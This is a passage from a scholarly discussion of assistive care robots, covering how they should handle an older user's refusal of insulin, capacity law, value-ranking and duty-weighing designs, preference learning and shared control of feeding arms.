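None of these grounds seems strong enough to let a relative decide about the user's insulin. Carers can, however, decide how much of their own time to give. If the user's daughter says she won't drive over every time her mother refuses a dose, she is making a decision about her own life, and the robot needs someone else to call. The distinction isn't perfectly clear, since a threat to withdraw help can put heavy pressure on someone who depends on it.

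Jenkins and Draper also conclude that carers may limit an older person's autonomy in the short term to protect it later. The argument has some force for insulin, because a user who becomes seriously ill may lose her home and most of her choices with it. But almost any risk to health is also a risk to later independence, so without a further limit, the same reasoning would justify making Marie walk to the window or taking away someone's wine.

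### Residents and staff in care homes

Care homes make such disagreements harder to settle, because staff have duties to many residents at once. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* reports interviews with 23 people at a Swiss nursing home, including five residents, eight caregivers and five therapists. They discussed a robot that would remind residents about therapy sessions and take them there. One relative said that a robot should "motivate but not decide".

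Everyone agreed that a resident's refusal should stand, but everyone except the residents wanted the robot to try to change the person's mind first. One therapist said that staff always try at least twice. Therapists also wanted the robot to report refusals to them so that they could step in. A resident could therefore stop the robot from persuading her further, but a therapist may then visit her.

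The consensus weakened when safety was at stake. Some residents wanted to walk back from therapy alone, but a caregiver objected that some of them could not judge the danger and that in such cases "safety comes first". The researchers propose that the robot discuss the risk with the resident, accept her decision and then notify staff. This seems sensible for a walk down a corridor, but it is a weaker guide to decisions about insulin, because the study asked about therapy, where one refusal usually does little harm.

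Medical staff and caregivers don't always agree either. The Swiss researchers summarise an earlier study in which both groups considered two dilemmas. The groups reached similar decisions about an older person who ignored a robot's medicine reminders. But they disagreed about a person who asked a robot to stop filming in the bathroom, where it was watching for falls. The medical staff wanted to respect the request immediately, while the caregivers saw the filming as part of their duty of care. A rule that gives authority to "the care team" would not settle this dispute.

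In *Designing for Caregiving*, Stegner and Mutlu (2022) asked caregivers more directly who should control a robot. They studied seven caregivers at a senior living community in the American Midwest and interviewed five. Four of the five wanted the robot to follow a hierarchy of authority. One thought a nurse manager should program its priorities, while caregivers could adjust them as needs arose. She also wanted staff to check that the robot's meals matched each resident's dietary needs, such as low salt or thickened drinks. Another pointed out that a robot can't simply obey residents, and recalled a resident who had said she wanted somebody to kill her.

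These are good reasons for limits and checks, but they don't show that staff should win every disagreement. Checking a thickened drink prevents the robot from choking someone by mistake, but it doesn't settle what should happen if a resident understands the risk of choking and asks for ordinary tea anyway. Stegner and Mutlu interviewed only staff about this, and residents might have drawn the hierarchy differently.

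*Situated Participatory Design* (Stegner, Senft and Mutlu, 2023) later consulted residents first. Nine residents aged 77 to 94 helped design tasks for a real robot, such as bringing mail or a bottle of water, and most tried them out in their own rooms. The researchers then took the designs to three caregivers in separate interviews. They kept the groups apart so that staff could object without causing tension, for example if a resident wanted the robot to deliver sweets and a nutritionist disapproved. The drawback is that staff speak last and the resident isn't there to reply. One caregiver wanted oversight of the robot but worried about how this would affect residents' independence.

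Disagreement can begin earlier, over what the robot is for. In the first of two case studies, Jayaraman and colleagues worked with five people who had dementia or mild cognitive impairment, and eight professionals who cared for people with these conditions, to design robots in the United States and Mexico. The people with impairments wanted an active robot that would help them learn, remember and solve problems for themselves. "The machine shouldn't think for me," one of them said. The professionals mostly imagined a more passive robot that would help with physical care and keep people company. They also suggested it could call the family if someone wandered off.

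The second case study concerned people with cancer in hospital emergency departments. Nine health workers were enthusiastic about a robot that would regularly ask patients about their pain. The two patients who took part were happy with how staff had managed their pain, and wanted technology that would deliver supplies, help staff work efficiently and support patients in getting the right diagnosis. Jayaraman and colleagues recruited nine patients over a year, but only these two were well enough or free to take part, so the sickest people probably had the least influence.

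With samples this small, the clashes show only that such differences occur. Still, they illustrate a limit to the user's veto. If a hospital consults only its staff and buys the pain robot, a patient can refuse to talk to it, but refusing won't get her the robot she wanted. To influence that choice, she needs a say when the robot is being designed. Jayaraman and colleagues decline to recommend whom designers should prioritise and instead point them to research on disability and accessibility.

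### Capacity, support and substitution

Participants in the ACCOMPANY groups thought that people might give less weight to a user's choices if she was losing her mental abilities. The law uses a more exact concept, decision-making capacity, which is a person's ability to make a particular decision at the time it needs to be made. Someone may be able to choose her lunch but not decide whether to have an operation, or may be able to do both in the morning but neither at night.

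In supported decision-making, others help a person who has difficulty with a decision to understand the choice, reach a decision and communicate it, for example by reading a leaflet aloud to her. The decision stays hers. In substituted decision-making, someone else decides for her, for example by signing a consent form in her place.

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, allows both but puts support first. It presumes that an adult has capacity. She lacks it only if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to do at least one of the following: understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. An unwise decision doesn't prove that she lacks capacity. Others must take all practicable steps to help her decide before treating her as unable to do so. If these steps fail, someone else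 may decide in her best interests, taking account of her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values.

By contrast, Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities states that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity means that the law recognises a person as someone who holds rights and can exercise them. States must provide the support that people need to use it. In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the UN committee that monitors the convention held that poor decision-making ability never justifies taking away a person's legal capacity, and it called on states to replace substituted decision-making with support.

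The two approaches differ most over someone who can't reach or express a decision even with help.

| | Mental Capacity Act 2005 | General Comment No. 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Can others decide against her stated wishes? | Yes, if she lacks capacity for this decision | No, because she keeps her legal capacity |
| What should guide them if they can't find out what she wants? | Her best interests, including what they know of her wishes and values | The best interpretation of her will and preferences |

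Defenders of the committee's position point out that others have long used judgements about mental ability to overrule disabled people who disagreed with them. Critics reply that, under this position, a person could be left to die because of a choice she did not understand. The committee's comments carry authority but don't bind states the way the convention does, and many countries still allow substituted decisions.

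### The refused insulin, case by case

Take first the user who understands the risk and is tired of injections. Under the Mental Capacity Act, she can refuse, even if everyone else finds her decision foolish and even if it endangers her life. General Comment No. 1 leads to the same result. The nurse and daughter can try to persuade her, and the doctor can suggest a different treatment, but all they have is a right to be heard. If a robot injected her anyway, it would do something that the nurse standing beside it had no right to do. (Who would be liable for this is a separate question.)

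Suppose she usually has the capacity to decide about her treatment, but this evening she seems confused and pushes the robot away. Designing the robot to ignore a refusal because the person is confused could be disastrous with insulin. Confusion in a person with diabetes can be a sign of dangerously low blood sugar, which insulin would lower further. It can also be a sign of very high blood sugar, for which she may need insulin urgently. Someone has to find out which it is before anyone gives her anything.

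Capacity concerns this decision at this moment, so stakeholders can't settle it at design time. The robot also can't settle it by looking up the user's diagnosis or reading confusion in her face. Under the Act, a carer who treats someone without her consent must take reasonable steps to establish whether she has capacity, and must reasonably believe that she lacks it and that the treatment is in her best interests. To restrain her, the carer must also believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. A person has to make these judgements on the spot. If the user is likely to recover soon and the dose can wait, the carer has a reason to wait and ask her again.

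The robot could still support her by explaining the dose in short sentences, showing a picture, turning off the television, or letting her point instead of speaking. Trying the robot out can also help. Stegner and colleagues found that some residents worked out what they wanted only after using the robot. One had asked it to bring the morning newspaper but decided after a single trial that another task would suit it better. A user who can't say in the abstract how she wants the robot to respond to a refusal may know after a week of its reminders.

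Her earlier instructions may also matter. While she had capacity, she might have refused a treatment in advance, such as antibiotics if she develops severe dementia. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a refusal that is valid and covers the situation binds her carers once she lacks capacity. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be in writing, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if her life is at risk. The robot would need this refusal among its defeaters, or its rule for critical medicine would lead it to give the antibiotic.

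An instruction in the other direction has less force. Suppose she once told the robot, "If I refuse my insulin in the evening, give it to me anyway." If she has capacity this evening, her present refusal overrides the old instruction. If she lacks capacity, the instruction is good evidence of what she would want, but under the Act a carer still has to decide whether an injection is in her best interests. General Comment No. 1 encourages people to plan ahead for times when they can't communicate their wishes, but here she is communicating a wish, and it contradicts her plan. Philosophers call such plans Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had himself tied to the mast, and disagree about whether the earlier or the later self should prevail.

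A rule that makes the robot give critical medicine despite a refusal should not be the general default, because it is wrong for users with capacity and skips the judgement that a person has to make for users without it. A better version might read: "When the user refuses a critical medicine, explain the risk and offer it once more, but do not give it without her agreement. If she does not respond or seems unable to follow, do not give it, and call a nurse at once." If she refuses again, the robot could alert someone she chose at set-up. The focus groups would probably go further and require an alert once the danger became serious, even if she objected.

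Under this version, a user who is too confused to agree might come to harm before the nurse arrives, when a forced dose would have saved her. But force from a robot would rarely help much. An inhaler does little unless the user breathes in, and a tablet does nothing unless she swallows it. Of the medicines in this example, insulin is the easiest for a robot to give to an unwilling person, but it is also the one where a mistaken dose could kill her.

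### Deciding with other people

So far, the user has been on one side of the disagreement and everyone else on the other, which many philosophers, particularly feminist ones, think misdescribes how people run their lives. On their relational view, people develop and exercise self-determination with others. A person learns what she wants by talking to people she trusts, and she often needs their help to act on it. Depending on others doesn't make her choices less her own, though being dominated or neglected can.

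Accounts of everyday care support this, because they don't always describe a contest over who gets to decide. A caregiver in Stegner and Mutlu's study said of residents' routines that "sometimes they don't even know what the routine is until you start working together". In Jayaraman and colleagues' first case study, a participant with cognitive impairment who considered himself stubborn wanted a robot that would offer its own point of view and act as an intermediary.

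The relational view also changes what a designer would look for at mealtimes. If a feeding arm lets the user control every spoonful but takes all her attention, she may be unable to join the conversation at the table. She might prefer her husband to choose the next bite while she talks. A measure that counted only the decisions she made herself would record this as a loss. Someone who takes the relational view would ask whether she wanted the arrangement, whether she could change it, and whether her husband noticed when she had had enough.

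The main objection is that sharing a decision can hide pressure. If a user makes a choice together with the people around her, it may be hard to tell whether she agreed or just gave up, and they can easily mistake their own wishes for hers. Draper and Sorell describe a mild form of this pressure, which they call "let's do it together" coaxing. If an older woman is afraid of tripping in the park, offering to walk with her takes her fear seriously. But if she has said that she doesn't like walking in the rain, offering to get wet with her ignores her reason and treats her like a reluctant child. They suspect that a robot's coaxing might always be patronising, since a robot can't appreciate the purpose of the walk.

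Defenders of the relational view can answer that this kind of pressure is wrong on their view too, because a relationship that wears someone down doesn't support her self-determination. That is fair, but it leaves a nurse or a robot with no way to know when to stop. The user may want her daughter's opinion, the nurse's explanation and a second reminder from the robot before she decides about the insulin. Once she has heard them and still says no, she needs a veto that holds even if the others think the conversation isn't finished.

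## Adjusting values and the amount of help during use

A user can veto an injection, but most of what makes help good or bad happens when she hasn't refused anything. She may want the robot to knock before it brings her insulin, or to keep quiet while she struggles with the lid of the pillbox. A human carer usually learns these preferences over weeks of working with her, and some writers on care think no designer could specify them all in advance.

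### Care worked out in practice

Poulsen and Burmeister (2019), in *Overcoming carer shortages with care robots*, argue that good care is "determinative in practice", meaning that carers learn what it requires while looking after a particular person. A nurse who accepts a duty to help still has to work out when, how and how much to help this patient. Laws and professional codes forbid her to neglect his safety, but they leave her to decide how to keep him safe. Patients also differ in how much direction they want. Poulsen and Burmeister cite earlier work in which some people preferred firm instructions, while others accepted only suggestions.

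This is a good reason to leave some decisions open at design time, but a weaker reason to let the robot make them. The argument is about what people learn from each other, and a robot learns only what its sensors and software can pick up.

*Designing Robots for Care* (van Wynsberghe, 2012) proposes care-centred value-sensitive design, which gives this work to people instead. Value-sensitive design means taking people's values into account throughout the design of a technology. Critics objected that it had no ethical basis for choosing which values to promote. Van Wynsberghe takes that basis from care ethics, a tradition that approaches moral problems through relationships, roles and responsibilities.

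Her main source is the political theorist Joan Tronto, who divides care into four stages, each with its own value. In the medicine case, someone notices that the user needs insulin (attentiveness), takes on the task of meeting that need (responsibility), gives the dose properly (competence) and finds out from the user whether the care met her need (reciprocity). A dispenser that releases the right tablet on time but can't detect how the user reacted leaves out the last stage.

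In a 2016 paper, van Wynsberghe adds that care responds to what a person needs to survive or be well, not to what they want. People need water, for example, but only want beer. This distinction is harder to apply to a knock on the door, which one user may need for her sense of dignity and another may find silly.

The method has six steps. The design team describes how carers do a task without the robot, then identifies the values and responsibilities involved. Next, it describes the robot, works out how the robot would change the task, compares the two situations and makes recommendations. An ethicist and a roboticist do this together, before or after the robot is built. They can repeat the steps for a new prototype, but the method doesn't give the robot a way to adjust to a user by itself.

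Evidence that the method works is thin. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024) reports finding no empirical study that had followed it. Landuyt (2026), in *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, an engineering thesis, has since tried it on a robot that moves through care-home and hospital corridors. Landuyt found that the steps cover describing a robot and evaluating it, but not building it. Engineers make many value choices while building a robot, often without noticing. For example, when they use standard navigation software that minimises travel time, they put speed ahead of making the robot seem approachable.

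Landuyt also asked 20 people, including care receivers, caregivers and managers, to compare the robot's behaviour in different settings. They judged the same movements differently depending on the setting, which suggests that even a carefully designed robot needs adjusting after delivery.

### Fixed values and personal values

Poulsen and Burmeister build on van Wynsberghe's method but object that it still has designers making trade-offs that patients should make. They therefore divide values into two groups. Intrinsic values are the goals of care, such as safety, well-being and freedom, and designers fix these in advance. Extrinsic values are a particular patient's preferences about how to reach those goals, for example with more independence or more company. The robot learns these and trades them off during use. Designers still fix some details, such as how fast a robotic limb moves.

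The robot keeps a ranked list of each patient's personal values and considers the highest-ranked first when choosing an action. To keep the list up to date, it asks the patient or a guardian, listens to what they say unprompted, consults other carers and checks its own interpretation.

Poulsen and Burmeister tested the idea with written stories about a medicine-delivery robot. In one, a patient has overslept and is getting out of bed partly dressed. The robot is outside the door and doesn't have this information. The table shows what the robot does when each of three values is at the top of the list, and how the 50 people who completed an online survey responded when imagining themselves as the patient.

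| Top value | What the robot does | Felt it treated them as they wanted | Would trust its decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Knocks | 45 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Independence | Knocks, and doesn't call a carer | 41 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| Social connectedness | Lets itself in and gives a reminder | 38 of 50 | 37 of 50 |

An average of 38 people trusted the decision across the survey's two stories. But only 20 per cent said they would inherently trust the robot, while 66 per cent said they would first need to understand how it makes decisions. Poulsen and Burmeister conclude that users trust known robot decisions and not unknown ones.

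That conclusion rests mostly on a single question, and respondents were never shown an unknown decision. The known decisions also came with a favourable explanation, because each story described what the patient valued and how the robot had taken it into account. Another 52 people started the survey but didn't finish it, and only 12 of those who finished were aged 50 to 79. Still, the result suggests that people want a robot to explain its decisions, and 82 per cent also wanted to be able to change how it decides.

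Poulsen and Burmeister want their proposed robot to run on software that imitates some functions of human consciousness, such as awareness of its surroundings and an inner moral dialogue. They concede that patients probably couldn't examine or change how such a robot makes ethical decisions. A plain ranked list of values would serve these patients better, since they could at least read it.

The division between the two groups of values is also inconsistent. Privacy is a fixed value in Poulsen and Burmeister's example of bathing a patient, but the patient can rank it low in the bedroom story. That story's sample list even puts consent in the "less valued" category. Someone who likes unexpected visitors may well care less than others about being asked first, but this doesn't give a robot permission to ignore her when she says no.

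When a user refuses insulin, safety conflicts with freedom. Designers have fixed both as intrinsic values, so the user's personal ranking doesn't resolve the conflict. Her ranking can determine whether the robot knocks before bringing the insulin, but not what it does when she refuses the dose.

### A principle learned from ethicists' judgements

Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, address conflicts of this kind by starting from prima facie duties, which bind unless a stronger duty overrides them. Philosophers who defend this view often say the right choice is obvious in a particular case, but don't give a general rule for weighing the duties. The Andersons use a program called GenEth to infer such a rule from cases on which ethicists agree.

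Suppose a patient refuses an important medicine, and the robot can notify staff or keep quiet. Notifying scores +1 for preventing harm and −1 for respecting autonomy, while keeping quiet scores −1 and +1. The program subtracts the second pair from the first, which gives +2 for preventing harm and −2 for respecting autonomy. The ethicists judge that notifying is right, so the principle has to favour notifying when the differences are +2 and −2. The program searches for a principle that fits all the cases and is no more specific than they require.

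For medication reminders, it produced a principle under which notifying is preferable if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Notifying is better by at least 1 for preventing harm.
- It is better by at least 3 for doing good.
- It is worse by no more than 1 for preventing harm, 3 for doing good and 1 for respecting autonomy.

Missed insulin meets the first condition. For a missed vitamin, the differences might be 0 for harm, +2 for doing good and −2 for autonomy. These meet none of the conditions, so the robot does not notify staff. If the difference for doing good were +4, the robot would notify them even though nobody was in danger.

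The first two conditions don't mention autonomy, so the user's objection has no effect once either is true. This is a modest concern because the principle only covers whether to notify someone, and the ACCOMPANY focus groups also wanted the robot to call for help after a serious fall. The third condition is odder because it can hold even if notifying is worse for all three duties, by 1, 3 and 1. The program would have excluded this only if one of the ethicists' cases ruled it out.

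Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, show how an eldercare robot uses such a principle to choose among six actions. What the robot perceives, such as a low battery or a refused medicine, determines how each action scores on seven duties. The table gives their example for four of the duties; every action scores zero on the other three. The totals in the table are not part of their method.

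| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for use | Do good | Respect autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge battery | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Remind about medicine | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Engage with patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Warn patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Notify staff | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The robot's principle ranks reminding first. Simply adding the scores would tie reminding with charging and looking for a task, so the ranking depends on how the principle weighs one duty against another. The robot scores and ranks the actions again when the situation changes. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports simulated and physical versions of the robot.

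Anderson and Anderson illustrate how this might work over a day. A resident who is busy talking tells the robot that he will take his medicine later, and the robot accepts this. By the second reminder, a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in pain without it. When he ignores the robot, it explains the problem and then tells a nurse.

The Andersons also tested whether ethicists would make the same choices as the program. Five ethicists each answered 28 questions, and 123 of their 140 answers (88 per cent) matched the program's. However, one of the five had worked on the project, and 60 per cent of the questions came from cases the program had learned from.

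The method depends on agreement among ethicists. Anderson and Anderson accept this, and say it would be unwise to let such machines work in areas where ethicists can't agree. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues assume instead that people don't agree on a correct moral theory, and draw their cases from several ethical frameworks. Even if ethicists agree, that doesn't give them authority over the user.

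The three approaches take their input from different people at different times.

| Approach | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|
| van Wynsberghe | An ethicist and a roboticist study the care and the robot | No input until the team revises the design |
| Poulsen and Burmeister | Designers fix the essential values | The user or guardian, other carers and the robot's own observations change the ranking of personal values |
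| Anderson and Anderson | Ethicists judge cases, and a program infers the principle | Sensors and the user's answers change the scores, but not the principle |

The Andersons' robot responds to what the user says, but the user cannot tell it that she values her independence more than the ethicists assumed.

### Preferences and value priorities

A preference is about how to do something when all the options are acceptable, such as how fast the robot should approach or how close it should stop. A value priority is about which of the things the user cares about, such as privacy or safety, should give way when she can't have them all.

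The same setting can be a simple preference or a trade-off. If the user likes the robot to stay two metres away, it can usually do so. But if she often stumbles and the robot has to be within one metre to steady her, choosing the distance also means choosing how much safety to give up for comfort. To tell which kind of choice it is, someone has to ask what she or anyone else would lose.

Much of the research on adapting robots to users concerns preferences. In *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025), people taught a robotic arm how to hand over objects, and a small social robot how to gesture, by ranking examples of its behaviour. The method assumes that a behaviour's appeal is a weighted sum of its features, with weights that depend on the person. The robot estimates these weights from the rankings.

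A designer could make privacy and safety two of the features, but a weighted sum would then let enough extra privacy make up for any risk. The user would also have to rank outcomes such as lying on the floor for an hour and having a camera in her bathroom. She can't try these out as she can two ways of passing a cup, so her rankings would be much less reliable.

### Plain speech from people with paralysis

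Ranking many examples is also tiring. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (April 2026) tested whether people could say what they thought instead. Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of a robot fetching and placing objects in a kitchen. They gave their preferences for its speed, its distance from them and how often it should tell them what it was doing.

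Each participant tried a questionnaire, open comments and comparisons between pairs of settings. The questionnaire took an average of 4 minutes 10 seconds, and the open comments took 6 minutes 16 seconds. Comparing every pair would have required 153 choices, and participants had made only about 41 when the researchers stopped them after half an hour. Participants rated the open comments as less demanding than the comparisons on every measure of workload. Compared with the questionnaire, the open comments were rated lower for mental and physical demand but slightly higher on average for effort and frustration, which the researchers attribute to one exhausted participant. The researchers call the reduction in workload significant but report no significance test.

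A language model turned the comments into rules with reasons. One rule keeps the robot further away when it approaches from the side, because a user who had had a stroke was uncomfortable with it entering their personal space. The model converted the rules into decision trees that a robot could follow. Two experts checked all 42 rules and found that the trees matched them. Three occupational therapists judged that the results reflected what participants had said and posed no practical risks. A second language model chose the best of ten versions, but it checked only whether the trees were well formed, not whether they were good for the user.

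The study shows that people who can speak or type may be able to adjust a robot's manner with a few sentences. It doesn't show that a robot can learn their values, because no participant had to choose between safety and privacy or between health and being left alone. Shankar and colleagues include a category called "Values and Beliefs", taken from an occupational therapy framework, but their example entry is a person who dislikes having the robot on her left because it makes her feel unsafe. This explains her preference but doesn't show what she would give up to feel safer.

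The reasons could still be useful. If the robot records not just the distance a user prefers but also that she fears a collision, a carer can ask whether she would let the robot come closer after a fall.

### Matching help to need

In *Towards a Computational Model of Dignity to Guide Autonomous Assistive Robots*, Wilson and Tickle-Degnen (2018) propose that a robot should give a person as much help as she needs and no more. Too much help can make her dependent, while too little can leave her lost and discouraged. They use a scale from occupational therapy that runs from verbal encouragement at level 1 to complete assistance at level 9.

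In one example, a person sorting pills into a weekly grid puts one in the wrong place. The robot estimates how much help she needs based on her progress, the time since she last made progress, her recent need for help and signals such as a confused look. If it estimates her need at level 2, it tells her that she may have made a mistake. If she then hesitates and looks to it for guidance, it raises the estimate to level 3 and suggests moving the blue pill.

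The model scores how well an action preserves the person's autonomy as follows, where *n* is her need, *a* is the level of help and *c* is the largest possible gap between them:

autonomy = (*c* − |*n* − *a*|) / *c*

On a scale from 1 to 9, *c* is 8. Suppose her need is 3.

| Help given | Gap | Autonomy score |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, too little | 2 | 0.75 |
| Level 3, matched | 0 | 1.00 |
| Level 5, too much | 2 | 0.75 |
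| Level 9, far too much | 6 | 0.25 |

The paper's text makes clear that the robot should minimise the size of the gap, |*n* − *a*|, but the printed formula for choosing an action omits the absolute value bars. A robot following the printed formula would minimise *n* − *a*, which is 2 at level 1 and −6 at level 9, so it would always take over completely.

Even with this correction, the model treats too much and too little help as equally bad. This matters when the robot is unsure how much help she needs. Suppose it estimates that her need is equally likely to be 2 or 5. Level 2 and level 5 then both have an expected gap of 1.5. If excess help is three times as bad as missing help, the expected badness is 1.5 at level 2 and 4.5 at level 5, so the robot should choose level 2. If missing help is three times as bad, it should choose level 5. A proud user sorting vitamins might want the first weighting,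 while her daughter might want the second if the pills are heart medicine. Choosing a weighting means deciding which values take priority, even though it looks like adjusting the amount of help.

The model also assumes that a person who makes no progress needs help, but a user may make no progress because she has decided not to take her insulin. If the robot can't distinguish refusing from struggling, it will keep raising its estimate of her need, and at level 9 it would give her the injection. It should therefore ask whether she wants to continue before it increases its help. Wilson and Tickle-Degnen present the model as a first step and report no test with users.

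### When the user changes

People's preferences change, and a robot can adapt to them too slowly or too quickly. In Dennler and colleagues' method, each new ranking updates the robot's estimate of what the user likes, and old rankings count as much as new ones. Suppose the robot starts with even odds on whether a user prefers a slow or a fast approach, and her favourite is worth one unit of reward more to her than the other. She will then rank her favourite first about 73 per cent of the time, so each ranking changes the odds by a factor of 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. After she has ranked the slow approach first ten times, the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to 1. If she then changes her mind, she has to rank the fast approach first ten times to bring the odds back to even.

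A designer could have the robot give less weight to older answers. If each new ranking reduced the weight of all earlier ones by a fifth, three contrary rankings would be enough to change how the robot orders the person's values, but those rankings could come from three bad days. One of the experts Poulsen and Burmeister consulted worried that their robot would become "insufferable" if it kept checking what the patient valued, and another worried that it might reorder her values too readily.

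Fast fading suits preferences, because the robot approaching the user at the wrong speed for a day does little harm. Value priorities should change more slowly, and only after someone has talked to the user about them. The robot should still follow her decisions in the meantime. If she refuses to let it into the bathroom today, it should stay out, whether or not her general views on privacy have changed.

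Dementia makes this harder because a person's values can change as the disease progresses. No one can determine from the robot's data whether the person's earlier or present values should guide their care. This is the same disagreement that arises over Ulysses contracts.

The robot can also cause the drift. If it helps a little too much with the pillbox each morning, the user may lose practice and need more help, which the robot then provides. The autonomy score would stay at 1.0 because the help would match her need at every step. Only a longer record, or an occasional morning with less help, would show that she was losing a skill.

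### Steering the user, and steering the robot

A robot could use what it has learned about a user's values to pressure her. Poulsen and Burmeister's design treats personal values as means to the fixed goals of care, so a robot could use a lonely patient's love of company to get her to take a tablet. An early version of their robot tried to persuade patients, partly by bringing the medicine to their mouths, and the experts objected. The nurse ruled out threats, intimidation, misdirection and lying. The robotics academic thought the robot should call for help instead of coercing someone who might already have taken the dose. The computer ethicist suggested that the robot could stand in front of the television, which is gentler but still wears the patient down.

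Poulsen and Burmeister removed the persuasion before the survey, so the favourable results don't show how people would react to a robot that kept trying to persuade them. A simple safeguard would be to let the robot use what it has learned to choose how it offers a medicine, but not to find new ways to pressure someone who has refused.

Other people could also influence the robot's behavior. It relies on guardians and carers to describe the patient's values, so a worried daughter could tell it, perhaps sincerely, that her mother puts health above everything. The robot should record who made each change and tell the patient, and nobody else should be able to lower the priority of the patient's privacy or consent while she can decide for herself. Software that enforces written rules during use could keep these limits in place whatever the robot learns.

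### When her words and behaviour disagree

A user may say that independence matters most to her and still let the robot open her pillbox every morning. A robot that learned from her behaviour would conclude that she doesn't value independence much, although she may accept the help because her hands hurt until the painkillers work, or because the robot offers it before she has had time to try. In the second case, the robot would treat the effects of its own behaviour as evidence of her wishes.

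What a user says she wants isn't always a better guide than her behavior. One care-home resident asked a robot for the morning newspaper but changed their mind after one trial, because they hadn't known what it would be like. Poulsen and Burmeister's robot asks patients about their values and also observes them, but its design doesn't specify whether the answers or the observations should count for more when they conflict.

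One workable rule is that the robot can become more careful in response to a user's behaviour without asking, but must ask before becoming less careful. If she flinches when it approaches, it can slow down at once, even if she once said she liked it fast. If she has asked it to knock but has called it in every day this week, it can ask whether she still wants it to knock. If she says yes, it should keep knocking, however often she calls it in.

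## Sharing control of the robot's movements

A user who has agreed to let the robot feed her lunch may still want some control over how the fork moves. On the decision ladder, moving the fork is execution, which Townsend and colleagues leave to the robot. But at each bite, the user may want to choose the next piece of chicken or stop the fork halfway because someone has told a joke.

The sense of doing a task oneself can matter a great deal. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues describe a man with quadriplegia who helped them design their robot. For a long time he let only his mother feed him, because he was so uncomfortable with other people doing it that he would rather not eat. If a robot did it, he said, "it would be me feeding me, and that would be huge".

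### Who sets the goal, the path and the moment

Moving an arm involves at least three choices: where it should end up, which way it should go and when it should move. The table shows who makes each choice in four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Goal | Path | Moment of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | User | User | User |
| Shared control | User, though the robot may have to infer it | User and robot together | User and robot together |
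| Supervised autonomy | User | Robot | User starts the movement and can stop it |
| Full autonomy | Robot, sometimes after a general instruction | Robot | Robot |

Shared control comes in several forms. In one, which Farhadi and colleagues call mode-switching, the user can drive the arm to a cup and let the robot finish the grasp. In another, which they call a parallel scheme, the user can steer a spoon while the robot keeps it level. In a third, the robot continuously mixes the user's commands with its own.

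Direct control seems the best choice for self-determination, but it can be very laborious. A joystick handles two or three directions at a time, while an arm may have seven joints, so the user has to switch between modes, typically one for moving the gripper and another for turning it. In *Point and Go*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 11 non-disabled people in their twenties to pick up a banana, pour cereal and open a cabinet. With standard controls, a trial averaged 112 seconds, 11 mode switches and 53 pauses. The researchers then changed the joystick control so that pushing forward moved the arm in the direction the gripper was pointing. Participants still made every movement themselves, but the averages fell to 77 seconds, 7 switches and 31 pauses.

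Better controls can therefore do some of what engineers use autonomy for, but probably not enough for many users. One participant in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) had access to a robotic arm with no autonomous features. He would control every movement, but he estimated that picking up one piece of fruit and bringing it to his mouth would take him 45 minutes.

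### Inferring the goal

To help someone reach for an object, the robot has to know which object she wants. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) have the robot infer this from the way she moves the arm, so she doesn't have to tap the object on a screen and tap again whenever she changes her mind.

The simplest method is to assume that she wants whatever is nearest to the position she is commanding. This ignores where she came from. A better method compares her route so far with the best route to each object, and treats an object as unlikely if she would have to be taking a long detour to reach it. In a simplified form:

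P(goal, given her movement) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−detour)

P(goal) is how likely the goal was before she moved. The detour is the cost of going from the start to the goal through her current position, minus the cost of the best direct route.

Suppose the fork starts 40 centimetres from a grape and 50 from a potato. After she moves it 20 centimetres, it is 25 from the grape and 30 from the potato. The simple method picks the grape because it is nearer. But if she wanted the grape, her route would be 20 + 25 = 45 centimetres long, a detour of 5. Her route to the potato would be 20 + 30 = 50 centimetres, with no detour. If both foods were equally likely at the start and each 5 centimetres of detour divides a food's odds by e, the potato now has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

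Dragan and Srinivasa compared the two methods on the recorded movements of eight students reaching for one of two objects. The method that took account of the route identified the right object for significantly more of each movement. The students always had to reach for the farther object, which put the simple method at a disadvantage, but the researchers judged that the simple method would have done worse even without that disadvantage.

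The inference is less reliable when people's movements don't fit its assumptions. Some of the students moved one joint at a time, which can look like an indirect route to every possible goal. People who steer with a mouth joystick or have a tremor may move in other ways that don't fit.

The starting probabilities can also reflect someone's values. A developer could set them equal or base them on what the user usually eats first. If a clinician had them raised for vegetables, the arm would be more likely to interpret an ambiguous movement as a sign that the user wants broccoli. The user might never find out why the arm kept drifting toward the broccoli.

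### Blending two commands

Once the robot has inferred a goal, it can work out how it would move there and combine this with what the user is doing. Dragan and Srinivasa show that many earlier methods fit one formula:

final command = (1 − *a*) × user command + *a* × robot command

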